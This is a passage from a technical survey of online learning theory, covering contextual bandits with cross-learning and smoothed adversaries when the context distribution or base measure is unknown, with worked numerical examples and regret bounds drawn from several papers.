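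The theorems do not yet cover this combination directly. Marinov and colleagues assume that the Player knows the payoff function and observes the opponent's full move ℓ after each round. In the forecasting game, the full move is Nature's outcome probability in every context, but the Player sees only one outcome in one context. The expected payoff also depends on Q, which the Player does not know.

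## When the estimated distribution is used as a divisor

In the approachability strategy, the Player averages payoffs over the estimated distribution, so an estimation error adds at most a multiple of its TV to the bound. Some methods for bandit feedback instead divide by a probability computed from the estimate. For these methods, the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one matters more than the TV.

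### Importance weighting

A Player who sees only the loss of the action it played can use importance weighting to estimate the losses of all K actions without bias. If the Player plays action k with probability p(k), it estimates the loss ℓ(k) as ℓ(k)/p(k) when it plays k and as 0 otherwise. The expected value of this estimate is p(k) · ℓ(k)/p(k) = ℓ(k). For an action with loss 0.5 and probability 0.02, the estimate is 25 in about one round out of 50 and 0 in the others.

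EXP3, the standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, runs Hedge on these estimates ℓ̂. Its expected regret is at most

(ln K)/η + η · Σ E[p_t(k) · ℓ̂_t(k)²], summed over all rounds t and actions k.

The mean square of an estimate is at most 1/p_t(k), so each action contributes at most 1 per round. The second term is therefore at most ηKT, and setting η = √(ln K / (KT)) gives a bound of 2√(KT ln K). For 10 actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 9,600, compared with 1,070 for Hedge under full feedback.

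### Cross-learning

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The context x is the item's value to the bidder, and the action is the bid. A bidder that wins with a bid of 0.4 can compute that it would have earned 0.5 at a value of 0.9 and 0.2 at a value of 0.6. If it loses, it knows that the bid would have earned nothing at any value. *Contextual Bandits With Cross-Learning* (Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2018) uses the term cross-learning for this kind of feedback, in which playing an action reveals its loss in every context but not the losses of the other actions.

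The contexts are independent draws from a distribution Q, and Nature is oblivious. The comparison class contains every rule that assigns one action to each context, and the benchmark is the rule with the lowest expected loss under Q. A benchmark chosen in hindsight would be too strong. Suppose there are two actions, and for each round and context a coin toss determines which action has loss 1 and which has loss 0. If there are so many contexts that none occurs twice, some rule has zero total loss in hindsight, but the Player's expected total loss is T/2.

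Without cross-learning, the Player can run a separate copy of EXP3 for each of the C contexts, which gives a regret of order √(CKT) up to logarithms. With cross-learning, one observation can update all copies. Let p_t^x(k) be the probability of playing k in context x. Before the context arrives, the overall probability of playing k is

u_t(k) = Σ Q(x) · p_t^x(k), summed over all contexts x.

If the Player plays k in round t, the estimator of Balseiro and colleagues is

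ℓ̂_t(k, x) = ℓ_t(k, x) / u_t(k) for every context x,

and it is 0 for all other actions. Each estimate is correct on average because the Player observes action k with probability u_t(k). In the regret bound, the contribution of action k is at most p_t^x(k)/u_t(k) in context x. Averaged over contexts, this is u_t(k)/u_t(k) = 1. The regret is therefore of order √(KT ln K), as if there were only one context.

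This result requires the contexts to be independent. Balseiro and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(CKT) when Nature also chooses the contexts. Nature can divide the game into C blocks, show a single context in each block and make all actions equally good in every other context, so what the Player learns in one block doesn't help in the next.

### A small error in a small divisor

The Player can compute u_t(k) only if it knows Q. Suppose context A occurs in 98% of rounds and context B in 2%, but the Player assumes 99% and 1%, so the TV is 0.01. Action 1 was expensive in A early in the game, and the Player now plays it whenever B occurs but almost never in A. The losses in A then change to 0.5 for action 1 and 0.7 for action 2:

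| | True loss in A | True probability of play | Assumed probability of play | Average loss estimate in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Action 2 | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The loss estimate for action 1 is twice what it should be, although the assumed probability is off by only 0.01. The Player therefore keeps playing action 2 in A and loses about 0.196 per round more than necessary. Playing more rounds does not correct this, because the estimates push the probability of action 1 in A closer to zero. With full feedback, the same error in Q would do no harm, since the Player would see both losses.

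Overestimating the divisor is less dangerous than underestimating it. An overestimate makes an action's loss look too small, so the Player plays that action more often. As the action's probability rises, the relative error shrinks.

This suggests adding a small constant γ to every divisor. Doing so multiplies the estimates by u/(u + γ), which makes them too low and adds at most KγT to the regret, so γ must be small. Schneider and Zimmert (2024), in *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions*, note that a γ large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability leads to regret of order T^(2/3).

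Their Lemma 1 shows that a smaller constant is enough if the divisor only has to be safe on average. Let μ̂ be the mean of n independent draws between 0 and 1 whose true mean is μ. Then

E[1/(μ̂ + 16/n)] ≤ 1/μ.

Sampling noise raises the average of 1/μ̂ because 1/μ is convex. To leading order, the increase is at most 1/(nμ²), and adding 16/n to the divisor lowers the result by about 16/(nμ²). For n = 3,162, 16/n is about 0.005, while Hoeffding's inequality requires a margin of 0.047 to cover a single estimate with a failure probability of one in a million.

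### Past contexts shape the policy

A second difficulty is that Lemma 1 requires independent draws. The obvious estimate of u_t(k) is the average of p_t^x(k) over the contexts x seen so far, but those contexts also influenced which actions the Player tried and what it learned from them. They therefore helped shape the policy p_t (the family of mixed actions, one per context), so the Player would be evaluating the policy on the data it was fitted to.

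As an extreme case, suppose there are a million equally likely contexts, 100 different ones have occurred, and the policy plays action k in exactly those 100. The estimated probability of playing k is 1, while the true probability is 0.0001. The policy's actual dependence on the observed contexts is weaker, but the usual concentration inequalities still don't apply. A bound that covers all possible policies at once would avoid the problem, but Schneider and Zimmert point out that it would again depend on the number of contexts.

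### The cost of not knowing Q

Balseiro and colleagues' first method for an unknown Q avoids both difficulties. It divides by p_t^x(k) for the context x that occurred, a probability the Player always knows. The estimates remain unbiased but vary more. If the Player tries action k in a context where its probability is 0.001, the method multiplies the loss by 1,000 in every context, including those where the Player plays k most of the time.

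To limit this effect, the method plays every action with probability at least α. The forced exploration adds up to KαT to the regret, and the variance adds a term of order ηT/α. With the best choice of α and η, the regret is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). Balseiro and colleagues obtain the same rate from a simple analysis of a Player who first estimates Q and then treats the estimate as exact.

Schneider and Zimmert recover the rate for a known Q. The table leaves out constants and logarithms:

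| Method | Divisor | Regret | K = 10, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balseiro and colleagues, Q known | exact average over contexts | √(KT) | 3,200 |
| Balseiro and colleagues, Q unknown | probability in the current context | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Schneider and Zimmert, Q unknown | estimated average over contexts | √(KT) | 3,200 |

No algorithm can improve on √(KT) by more than logarithmic factors, because even the bandit problem without contexts has a lower bound of that order.

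### Separating estimation from play

Schneider and Zimmert's algorithm runs EXP3 in every context and divides the game into epochs of equal length L. It separates the contexts that shape a policy from those that measure it:

1. At the end of an epoch, the Player saves a copy of its current policy, called a snapshot.
2. During the next epoch, the Player uses the new contexts to estimate how often the snapshot would play each action. These contexts did not influence the snapshot, so they are independent draws for this purpose.
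3. In the epoch after that, the Player uses the estimates as divisors and records losses at the rates given by the snapshot, even though it plays its current policy.

The third step uses rejection sampling. Let s(k) be the snapshot's probability of action k in the current context and p(k) the current policy's. After playing k, the Player records the loss only with probability s(k)/(2p(k)). The probability of playing k and recording its loss is p(k) · s(k)/(2p(k)) = s(k)/2, which doesn't depend on the current policy.

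For example, let s(k) = 0.10. If p(k) = 0.16, the Player keeps 31% of the observations, and if p(k) = 0.08, it keeps 62.5%. In both cases, it records action k with probability 0.05. The divisor stays constant throughout the epoch, so the Player needs only one estimate for each action in each epoch.

Rejection sampling fails if p(k) is less than half of s(k), because the probability of keeping an observation would exceed 1. In that case, the Player plays the snapshot instead. With Schneider and Zimmert's learning rate, the policy changes so slowly that this almost never happens.

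Finally, the Player groups the rounds into pairs. It randomly picks one round of each pair to estimate frequencies and uses the other to estimate losses, so that the same context never serves both purposes. If û(k) is the estimated recording probability, the loss estimate is

ℓ̂(k, x) = 2ℓ(k, x) / (û(k) + 3γ/2)

whenever the Player records action k in a loss round. The factor of 2 makes up for the rounds set aside for frequencies. Rejection and pairing together leave only about a quarter of the rounds for estimating losses, which affects the constant in the bound but not the rate.

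The epoch length L balances two sources of regret. The Player has learned nothing yet in the first epoch, which can add up to L to the regret. Short epochs give poor frequency estimates, which adds a term of order KT/L. The two terms are equal at L = √(KT), and Schneider and Zimmert use this length up to logarithmic factors.

However, the constants are large. For 10 actions and a million rounds, the recommended settings give L ≈ 12,600 and γ ≈ 0.046. Two error terms in the proof are each 4KγT, so they sum to about 3.7 million, although the regret cannot exceed one million. Their sum falls below T only after about 16 million rounds, and below the explicit bound for the older K^(1/3)T^(2/3) method only after more than 10¹⁷ rounds. The algorithm may do much better than its proof guarantees, but the proven improvement is in the growth rate.

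### From expected regret to high probability

Schneider and Zimmert bound the expected regret, which can be low even when there is a small chance of a very large loss. For example, an expected regret of 3,200 over a million rounds is compatible with a 0.5% chance of losing 600,000.

*High Probability Bound for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Unknown Context Distributions* (Huang and Huang, 2025) shows that the same algorithm does not have this weakness. When its settings are adjusted to δ, its regret against any given rule is of order √(KT log(1/δ)), up to further logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − δ.

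A single epoch is too short for 1/û to be reliably close to 1/u, so Schneider and Zimmert bound only the average difference between the two. Huang and Huang instead add up the differences over all epochs. Because the epochs depend on each other only weakly, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel, and the sum is small with high probability even though individual differences may not be. Standard inequalities for such sums require bounded terms, but 1/û can be extremely large, so Huang and Huang replace the terms with bounded substitutes that equal the originals with high probability.

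### Bidding with an unknown value distribution

In the auction problem, the bidder's value is a random draw from an unknown distribution on [0,1], and Nature fixes the highest competing bid for every round in advance. The bidder learns only whether it won.

The bidder restricts itself to K evenly spaced bids so that it has a finite number of actions. Rounding a bid up to the next allowed one never turns a win into a loss and costs at most 1/K per round, or T/K in total. With the older K^(1/3)T^(2/3) method, the best choice of K is T^(1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4). With Schneider and Zimmert's algorithm, the sum √(KT) + T/K is smallest near K = T^(1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million auctions, the leading terms are about 31,600 for the older method and 10,000 for Schneider and Zimmert's.

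Balseiro and colleagues prove a lower bound of order T^(2/3) that holds even if the bidder's value never changes, so not knowing the value distribution worsens the rate by at most logarithmic factors. The same algorithm also achieves a √(KT) rate for sleeping bandits, where only some actions are available in each round. The context is then the set of available actions, so 10 actions produce 1,023 possible contexts.

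Both results assume that the competing bids do not depend on the bidder's value. Suppose the value is 1 or 0.4 with equal probability, and the highest competing bid is 0.7 when the value is high and 0.2 when it is low. The bidder can bid 0.3 or 0.75. If it always bids 0.3, it wins half of the auctions and estimates a profit of 0.35 per round at the high value, more than the 0.25 from bidding 0.75. But all those wins occur at the low value, so in each high-value round the bidder earns nothing and misses the 0.25 it would have earned by bidding 0.75. Knowing the value distribution exactly would not help, because the error comes from assuming independence.

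In practice, moderate dependence may do little harm. Balseiro and colleagues replayed 10 million auctions from an advertising exchange, in groups of 100,000, and let their algorithms bid in place of one participant. The correlation between that participant's values and the highest competing bids was about 0.4. The cross-learning algorithms still had clearly lower regret than algorithms that learned separately for each context. Balseiro and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open.

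A cautious bidder can also restrict cross-learning to similar values. If the contexts form r groups, with cross-learning within each group but not between groups, the regret is of order √(rKT), so having four groups instead of one would double it.

### When the distribution only guides sampling

*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li, 2026) studies a problem in which an error in the context distribution has a milder effect. The Player first collects T observations and may choose both the context and the action for each one, as a clinical trial can recruit particular patients. The Player then fits a policy and uses it on contexts drawn from Q. The average reward is a fixed linear function of d known features of the context and action.

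Assumed shares Q̂ tell the Player which observations will be most useful. Theorem B.1 bounds the expected shortfall per round of the learned policy, compared with the best one, by a quantity of order

√(β · (C + d · TV(Q, Q̂)) / T),

up to logarithms, once T exceeds order d². Here β describes the uncertainty of the regression, and C measures how hard the problem is when the Player knows Q. C lies between a constant and d.

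The whole expression is divided by T, so the shortfall tends to zero even if the TV error never shrinks. In the approachability bound, by contrast, a persistent TV error leaves a term that does not vanish. The last line of the published proof omits the division by T for the TV term, but the preceding steps support the theorem as stated.

The error stays limited because the algorithm uses Q̂ to average a measure of uncertainty over contexts and never divides by Q̂. It chooses the sampling plan that minimises this average. At least half of the plan is a design that covers all features, which keeps the uncertainty below 4d in every context. Replacing Q with Q̂ can therefore change the average by at most a multiple of d · TV(Q, Q̂). Even the worst Q̂ raises the bound only to the order of √(βd/T), the best possible worst-case rate with a known Q.

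If d = 100, C = 4 and the TV is 0.05, the sum C + d · TV is 9, compared with 4 when the TV is 0. Ignoring constants, the Player therefore needs 2.25 times as many observations for the same bound. A method that samples contexts passively from Q would have 100 in place of this sum, so it would need 25 times as many observations as the Player needs when the TV is 0.

The Player needs no divisor here because the rewards follow the same function throughout, so regression can combine observations regardless of how often the Player sampled each context. When Nature changes the losses from round to round, the Player must correct for how often it observed each action. The cross-learning results show the same difference. If the rewards are random with fixed averages, Balseiro and colleagues achieve regret of √(KT), up to logarithms, by averaging past observations, even if Nature chooses the contexts.

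Brunskill and colleagues also tested approximate distributions on data from more than 5,600 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin and on joke ratings by 2,000 users. They treated all contexts as equally likely and built Q̂ from a random sample a quarter as large as the full set. Such a Q̂ gives probability zero to at least three quarters of the contexts, so its TV from Q is at least 0.75. The results were sometimes slightly worse than with the full distribution, but they were similar overall and still better than those of the passive methods. This is probably because many people in the data have similar features, so a sample can represent the others well even when the TV is large.

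## Adversaries limited by a reference distribution

In the approachability and cross-learning results, chance supplies the contexts and Nature controls the rest of the game. A smoothed adversary has some control over the contexts too. In each round, Nature picks a distribution μ_t, and the context is a random draw from it. Nature may base μ_t on everything that has happened so far and may choose any label after the draw. The only restriction is that μ_t must not be too concentrated compared with a fixed distribution μ, the base measure. For a number σ between 0 and 1,

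μ_t(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ for every event A,

so no context is more than 1/σ times as likely under μ_t as under μ.

If σ = 1, μ_t cannot exceed μ anywhere, so the two are equal and the contexts are independent draws from μ. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. If μ is uniform on n contexts, the restriction is already gone at σ = 1/n, because Nature can then pick any single context with certainty.

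For thresholds on [0,1] with a uniform base measure and σ = 0.001, Nature has to draw each context from a distribution spread over a set of total length at least 0.001. The halving sequence from the first section therefore works for only about 10 rounds, after which the interval that still contains the true threshold is shorter than 0.001. If that interval has length w, the next context falls into it with probability at most w/σ, and the Player already knows the label of any context outside it.

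The base measure does not have to be a distribution that any data are drawn from. If Nature uses only K different distributions, in any order, each gives any event at most K times the probability that their average gives it. The average is therefore a base measure with σ = 1/K.

### A known base measure

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) analyses a Player who knows μ. The Player first builds a cover, a finite set of rules such that every rule f in the class has some g in the set with μ(f ≠ g) ≤ η. If the class has VC dimension d, about (1/η)^d rules are enough, ignoring constants. The Player then runs Hedge on the cover.

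Since f and g disagree with probability at most η under μ, they disagree with probability at most η/σ in any round. If the cover has N rules, the expected regret against a rule f fixed in advance is at most

√((T/2) ln N) + ηT/σ.

A finer cover adds little to the bound because N enters only through its logarithm. With η = σ/T, the second term is 1 and the bound is of order √(dT ln(T/σ)).

The best rule in hindsight is a harder benchmark, because it depends on the contexts. An adaptive Nature might steer them towards the places where some rule differs from its relative in the cover. Haghtalab and colleagues rule this out with a coupling, a thought experiment that generates Nature's contexts from independent draws:

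1. In each round, draw k independent points from μ.
2. Keep a point z with probability σ times the density ratio of μ_t to μ at z. This is at most 1 because Nature is smoothed.
3. Use the first point kept as the context. It has the distribution μ_t.

Each point survives with probability σ, so all k fail with probability (1 − σ)^k, at most e^(−σk). With σ = 0.1 and k = 207, the probability that all k fail in any of a million rounds is about 0.1%. Unless that happens, Nature's contexts are a subset of 207 million independent draws from μ. Standard results for classes with finite VC dimension imply that the fraction of these draws in each disagreement region is close to the region's probability under μ, for all pairs of rules at once.

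The resulting regret is of order √(dT ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)), up to logarithmic factors. For some classes, no algorithm can do better than order √(dT ln(1/(dσ))). σ therefore has little effect on regret when the base measure is known. For example, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 triples ln(1/σ), which multiplies its square root by about 1.7.

### A wrong base measure

This derivation is not from a published source. Suppose the Player builds the cover under a supplied measure μ̂, while the true base measure is μ, with TV(μ, μ̂) ≤ ε.

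- The cover ensures that f and its relative g disagree with probability at most η under μ̂.
- By the definition of TV, they disagree with probability at most η + ε under μ.
- Nature can therefore make them disagree with probability up to (η + ε)/σ in every round.

Against a comparator fixed in advance, the expected regret is then at most

√((T/2) ln N) + ηT/σ + εT/σ.

For ε = 0.001, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the last term is 10,000. For thresholds with η = 10⁻⁵, the other two terms are about 2,400 and 100. The error in the measure therefore accounts for most of the bound, although it is only a tenth of a percentage point. Dividing by σ raises it to 0.01 per round, however long the game lasts.

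An example comes within a factor of two of this term. Suppose the supplied measure is uniform on [0,1], while the true measure draws from an interval I of length 10⁻⁶ with probability 0.001 and from the uniform distribution otherwise. The total variation distance between them is just under 0.001. Nature can spread 1% of all contexts evenly over I. The true threshold is at the midpoint of I, and I lies inside one cell of the Player's grid. Every rule in the cover therefore gives all of I the same label and is wrong on half of it. The Player makes at least 5,000 mistakes in a million rounds, while the true threshold makes none.

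The density ratio matters more here than the total variation distance. If μ makes no event more than r times as likely as μ̂ does, then μ_t(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ ≤ r·μ̂(A)/σ for every event A, so Nature is a smoothed adversary with respect to μ̂, with σ/r in place of σ. If the cover is fine enough, r enters the regret bound only through a logarithm. In the example, r is about 1,000. With η = 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵, the Player's bound would be about 3,000 for Hedge plus 100 for the cover. But Nature could use an even shorter interval, and no cover helps if μ̂ gives probability zero to a region that Nature can reach.

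A Player who is unsure which of ten candidate base measures is correct can use their average. If the true one is among them, r is at most 10. For thresholds and a million rounds, r = 10 raises √(T ln(T/σ)) by about 7% when σ = 0.1. Overestimating σ has the same mild effect as using a wrong base measure with bounded r, so a very fine cover protects against both mistakes.

### R-Cover

The Player cannot simply estimate the base measure μ from the contexts, because they are drawn from the distributions μ_t, and Nature may leave parts of μ unused until late in the game. Blanchard therefore uses the contexts in place of μ.

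His simpler algorithm, Cover, divides the game into K epochs of equal length. At the start of each epoch, the Player lists every way that rules in the class can label the past contexts and selects one rule for each labelling. The Player then runs Hedge on the selected rules until the epoch ends. For thresholds, n distinct contexts allow n + 1 labellings. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of labellings is at most of order T^d.

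Cover does badly when two rules that agree on all the past contexts are likely to disagree on the next one. Nature can cause this by moving to new regions, but the base measure limits how often. A region that receives probability q in some round must have base measure at least qσ. If the regions do not overlap, there can be at most 1/(qσ) of them. With σ = 0.1, Nature can move all contexts to a new region 10 times or send 1% of them to a new region in each of 1,000 epochs. Blanchard's Proposition 7 generalizes this limit, up to logarithmic factors and an allowance of order d ln(T/σ) per epoch.

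An epoch lasts T/K rounds. If a fraction q of the contexts falls into a new region in each of 1/(qσ) epochs, the total number of such contexts is T/(Kσ), whatever the value of q. Hedge's regret over all K epochs is of order √(dKT), up to logarithmic factors. The best K balances these two terms and gives regret of order (dT²/σ)^(1/3). For d = 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the last expression is about 21,500.

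R-Cover, the recursive version, uses epochs of many lengths at once by halving the game, then halving each half, and so on. In the second half of each interval, it runs one copy of itself for each possible labelling of the contexts from the first half. It combines the copies with a variant of Hedge whose regret depends on how much the copies' losses differ from its own, not directly on the number of rounds. The extra copies therefore add little regret where new contexts hardly change the predictions.

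Theorem 2 bounds R-Cover's regret against the best rule in hindsight by a constant times ln^(5/2) T · √(dT/σ). The Player does not need to know μ or σ. But the logarithmic factor is large. With d = 1, σ = 0.1 and a constant of 1, the bound exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T reaches about 11 million.

### The price of not knowing the base measure

The rate √(dT/σ) is optimal up to logarithms. Blanchard proves that for some class of VC dimension d, every algorithm makes at least

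min( √(dT(1 − σ)/σ)/12, T/24 )

mistakes on average against some smoothed adversary, even if one rule in the class determines all the labels. In his proof, Nature mixes familiar contexts with a small share from new regions.

A version for thresholds shows what the Player is missing. Before the game, Nature tosses m coins and uses them to build the halving sequence x_1, …, x_m. The base measure puts probability (1 − σ)/m on each of these points and σ on the context 1, whose label is always 1. Nature divides the game into m blocks. In block j, the context is x_j with probability (1 − σ)/(mσ), the most that smoothness allows, and 1 otherwise.

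For a million rounds and σ = 0.1, Nature can use 3,000 points. Each block then has about 333 rounds, and x_j has probability 0.003 in each of them, so it appears at least once with probability 63%. Its label on first appearance is a fresh coin toss, so the Player makes at least 950 mistakes on average. A Player who knew μ would make at most one, because the position of each point reveals the label of the one before it and only the last label is uncertain. Like the original halving attack, this example needs extremely precise contexts.

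The table compares the growth rates for d = 1 and a million rounds, without constants and without logarithms of T:

| σ | Known base measure, √(T ln(1/σ)) | Unknown base measure, √(T/σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 830 | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 3,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,100 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,600 | 31,600 |

Knowing the base measure helps most when σ is small, but errors in it also do the most harm then. By the same rough comparison, the error term εT/σ exceeds √(dT/σ) once ε is greater than √(dσ/T). For d = 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this threshold is ε ≈ 0.0003. If the error is larger than this, using the supplied measure may be worse than having none.

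The Player can avoid deciding in advance whether to trust μ̂ by running Hedge with two experts, R-Cover and the method that uses μ̂. Its regret is then at most the smaller of the two experts' regrets plus √((T/2) ln 2), which is about 590 for a million rounds.

### Predicting numbers and probabilities

For real-valued predictions, Blanchard's guarantee covers only comparators fixed in advance. He left open whether a Player who does not know μ can also compete with the best function in hindsight. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (Chen and Yu, 2026) shows that this is possible under squared loss when Nature chooses the correct values freely between −1 and 1. The result applies to classes with finite pseudo-dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued functions.

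The Hedge-Cover algorithm runs Hedge on a very large set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a list of rounds and a prediction for each one. In all other rounds, it predicts with the first function, in a fixed order, that agrees with all its earlier predictions.

For every function f in the class, one hypothesis matches f's predictions up to rounding, and its list contains exactly the rounds in which the default would have deviated from f. Hedge gives shorter lists more initial weight, so each entry adds only a logarithmic amount to the regret. Under squared loss with bounded values, Hedge can keep its learning rate constant, which avoids the usual separate term of order √T. Smoothness then limits the number of deviations because it limits how much of the domain Nature can newly reach.

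For σ below 1, the regret is of order

d + √((1/σ − 1)·dT),

up to logarithms, where d is the pseudo-dimension. The term 1/σ − 1 matters when the contexts are nearly independent. With σ = 0.99, d = 1 and a million rounds, the expression is about 100, while √(dT/σ) is about 1,000. Chen and Yu prove a lower bound of order √((1/σ − 1)·dT) for linear functions in two or more dimensions, as long as this is less than T. For linear functions in one dimension, or if σ = 1, the regret grows only logarithmically with T.

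Hedge-Cover establishes what is statistically possible and is not meant for practical use. For T rounds, the number of hypotheses is (2T + 1)^T, or about 17 trillion when T = 10.

In other problems, the Player predicts a probability for each label and incurs the logarithmic loss −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the label that occurred. If the Player gives a label probability 0 and that label occurs, the total loss is infinite. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, avoid this by mixing every prediction with a small amount of the uniform distribution. With two labels and a mixing weight of 0.01, a probability of 0 becomes about 0.005, and the loss on each label is at most 5.3.

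Liu and Roy's first algorithm resembles Cover. At the start of each epoch, it selects a finite set of predictors that approximates the class on the past contexts and runs Hedge on this set. For classes with d parameters, the regret is again of order √(dT/σ). Liu and Roy, unlike Blanchard, assume that the labels are well specified, meaning that they follow the conditional probabilities of one predictor in the class. Their second algorithm replaces Hedge with the predictor that gives the past labels the highest probability. It needs a less demanding approximation but requires Nature to choose the contexts without regard to the labels and predictions. A lower bound shows that the rate is essentially optimal for some natural classes. Earlier work achieves faster rates when the Player knows μ.

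### Algorithms that a computer can run

R-Cover and the known-measure method both track a huge number of rules. A more practical approach is to search for a single good rule in each round. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the rule with the lowest total loss on the past data, and software can often do this at least approximately. An algorithm is called oracle-efficient if it needs only a moderate number of such searches and little other computation.

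Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, show that plain ERM, which does not use a base measure, learns from smoothed contexts if the labels are well specified. Their bound on its total squared error is of order √(dT)/σ. With independent contexts, the error can be as low as order ln T, but they prove that against a smoothed adversary ERM's total error can be of order √(dT), even if a rule in the class fits all labels.

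With arbitrary labels, ERM can fail even if there is only one context. Suppose the class contains the rules "always 0" and "always 1". Nature can work out which rule ERM will pick, then choose the opposite label. ERM is then wrong in every round, while the better of the two rules is wrong in at most half of them. Hedge avoids this by randomising and by changing its weights slowly.

In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022) stabilise ERM with invented data. Before each search, the Player draws a random number of contexts from the known base measure, gives them random labels and adds them to the real data. For yes/no labels, the regret is of order √(dT/√σ). When σ is small, this is worse than the inefficient method's √(dT ln(1/σ)), and no sufficiently fast algorithm can eliminate the whole difference. If the Player instead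 draws from a wrong measure μ̂ that gives no probability to a region Nature can reach, it invents no data there and may be as easy to exploit as plain ERM.

Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, remove the base measure by adding noise to the real data instead. Let the labels be +1 and −1. In each round, the Player

1. draws a fresh standard normal number G_s for every past round s,
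2. finds the rule f that maximises the sum of (y_s − G_s)·f(x_s) over the past rounds,
3. predicts with this rule.

In the example with one context, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √n after n rounds, so Nature can no longer be sure of the next prediction. A single new label changes the sum by 1, which changes the probability of each prediction by only about 1/√n.

When there are more contexts, Voitovych and colleagues must show that noise on old contexts also stabilises the prediction on a new one. They prove that if Nature is smoothed, a function that is small on the past contexts cannot often be large on the next. They apply this to the difference between their algorithm's average prediction and the average prediction of a version of Hedge that has the same noise and whose regret they can bound.

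The regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithms, with one search per round. The Player does not need to know μ, σ or T. The bound is √d times the optimum, or 10 times the optimum for a class of VC dimension d = 100. This extra factor disappears if a rule in the class fits all the labels.

### Independent contexts with adversarial labels

In hybrid online learning, the case σ = 1, contexts are independent draws from μ, but Nature still chooses the labels. Not knowing μ matters least in this case.

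In one simple method, the Player uses the first n rounds only to collect contexts, then runs Hedge on one rule for each possible labelling of them. With high probability, any two rules that agree on all n contexts disagree on a new one with probability at most of order (d ln n)/n. Over the rest of the game, this adds order dT(ln n)/n to the regret against a rule fixed in advance. With n = √(dT), the total regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithms. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the Player would collect 1,000 contexts. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) reports that Lazaric and Munos obtained a rate of √(dT ln T) in 2009.

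The method never estimates μ in TV. It only needs the observed contexts to reveal which rules are nearly interchangeable.

Efficient computation was harder to achieve. *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2024) gives the first oracle-efficient algorithm for an unknown μ, with regret of order √d · T^(3/4). Like the known-measure algorithm, it simulates future contexts, but it draws them from the contexts of earlier epochs. The usual proof requires simulated and real contexts to have the same distribution, which sampling from past contexts cannot ensure. Because past and future contexts are interchangeable draws from μ, Wu and colleagues instead bound the effect of swapping one for the other.

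For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for √T. Okoroafor and colleagues obtain the √T rate when Nature must also choose a labelling function from a known class before each round's context arrives, and the Player sees the whole function afterwards. The Player can then evaluate its rules on all past contexts under the new function, instead of learning from one label per round. If the losses formed by combining the Player's rules with Nature's functions have VC dimension d*, the regret is of order √(dT) + √(d*T), up to logarithms. If Nature's class is unrestricted, d* can be infinite and the guarantee may become useless.

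The extra restriction suits some zero-sum games in which each side chooses a function and the payoff depends on both functions' values at a random x. Okoroafor and colleagues use their algorithm to find approximate equilibria of such games from samples of x.

For yes/no labels, the restriction may no longer be necessary. Chen and Yu report that Buzaglo and Hazan (2026) achieve a bound of order √(dT) · (ln T)^(5/2) against arbitrary labels, using an oracle-efficient algorithm that also adds normal noise. The logarithmic factor is about 700 at a million rounds, so the bound improves on T^(3/4) only for much longer games.

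### Which restrictions make learning possible

Smoothness is one way to restrict Nature. A more general way is to require Nature to choose each μ_t from a family U of distributions. Blanchard and Kpotufe ask which pairs of rule class and family U allow the Player to make the average regret vanish.

Whether the Player can learn a family of rules depends on where the rules disagree. Suppose contexts are pairs (x, z), the distribution of x is always uniform on [0,1], and Nature chooses z freely. The Player can then learn thresholds on x but not thresholds on z, even though the family is the same.

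Blanchard and Kpotufe characterise exactly when the Player can learn a class with finite VC dimension against an oblivious Nature. Their condition uses a generalisation of the Littlestone dimension in which Nature presents a sequence of regions where two rules disagree, instead of single contexts. Each region must have probability at least ε under some distribution in U. The Player can learn if and only if, for every ε > 0, the length of such sequences is bounded.

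Against an adaptive Nature, the condition is more complicated, because Nature can aim at parts of a disagreement region from which it can keep attacking. Learning is possible if and only if, for every ε, Nature cannot continue such an attack for arbitrarily many steps. This characterization holds for all rule classes, including those of infinite VC dimension.

For linear classifiers, both conditions reduce to conditions on thresholds. A linear classifier projects the context onto a direction and compares the result with a threshold. The Player can learn the whole class if and only if it can learn the thresholds along each direction. For these classifiers, a single algorithm learns under every family that permits learning, without knowing which family Nature uses. It is an open question whether such an algorithm exists for every class when Nature is oblivious. Blanchard and Kpotufe suspect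 that one may not exist in general when Nature is adaptive.

A Player who has not yet settled on a rule class needs a family that works for all of them. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, determine which families allow learning for every class with finite VC dimension. The condition, generalised smoothness, is that there are a base measure μ_0 and a function ρ such that

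μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ_0(A)) for every μ in U and every event A,

where ρ(a) tends to 0 as a does. Ordinary smoothness is the case ρ(a) = a/σ.

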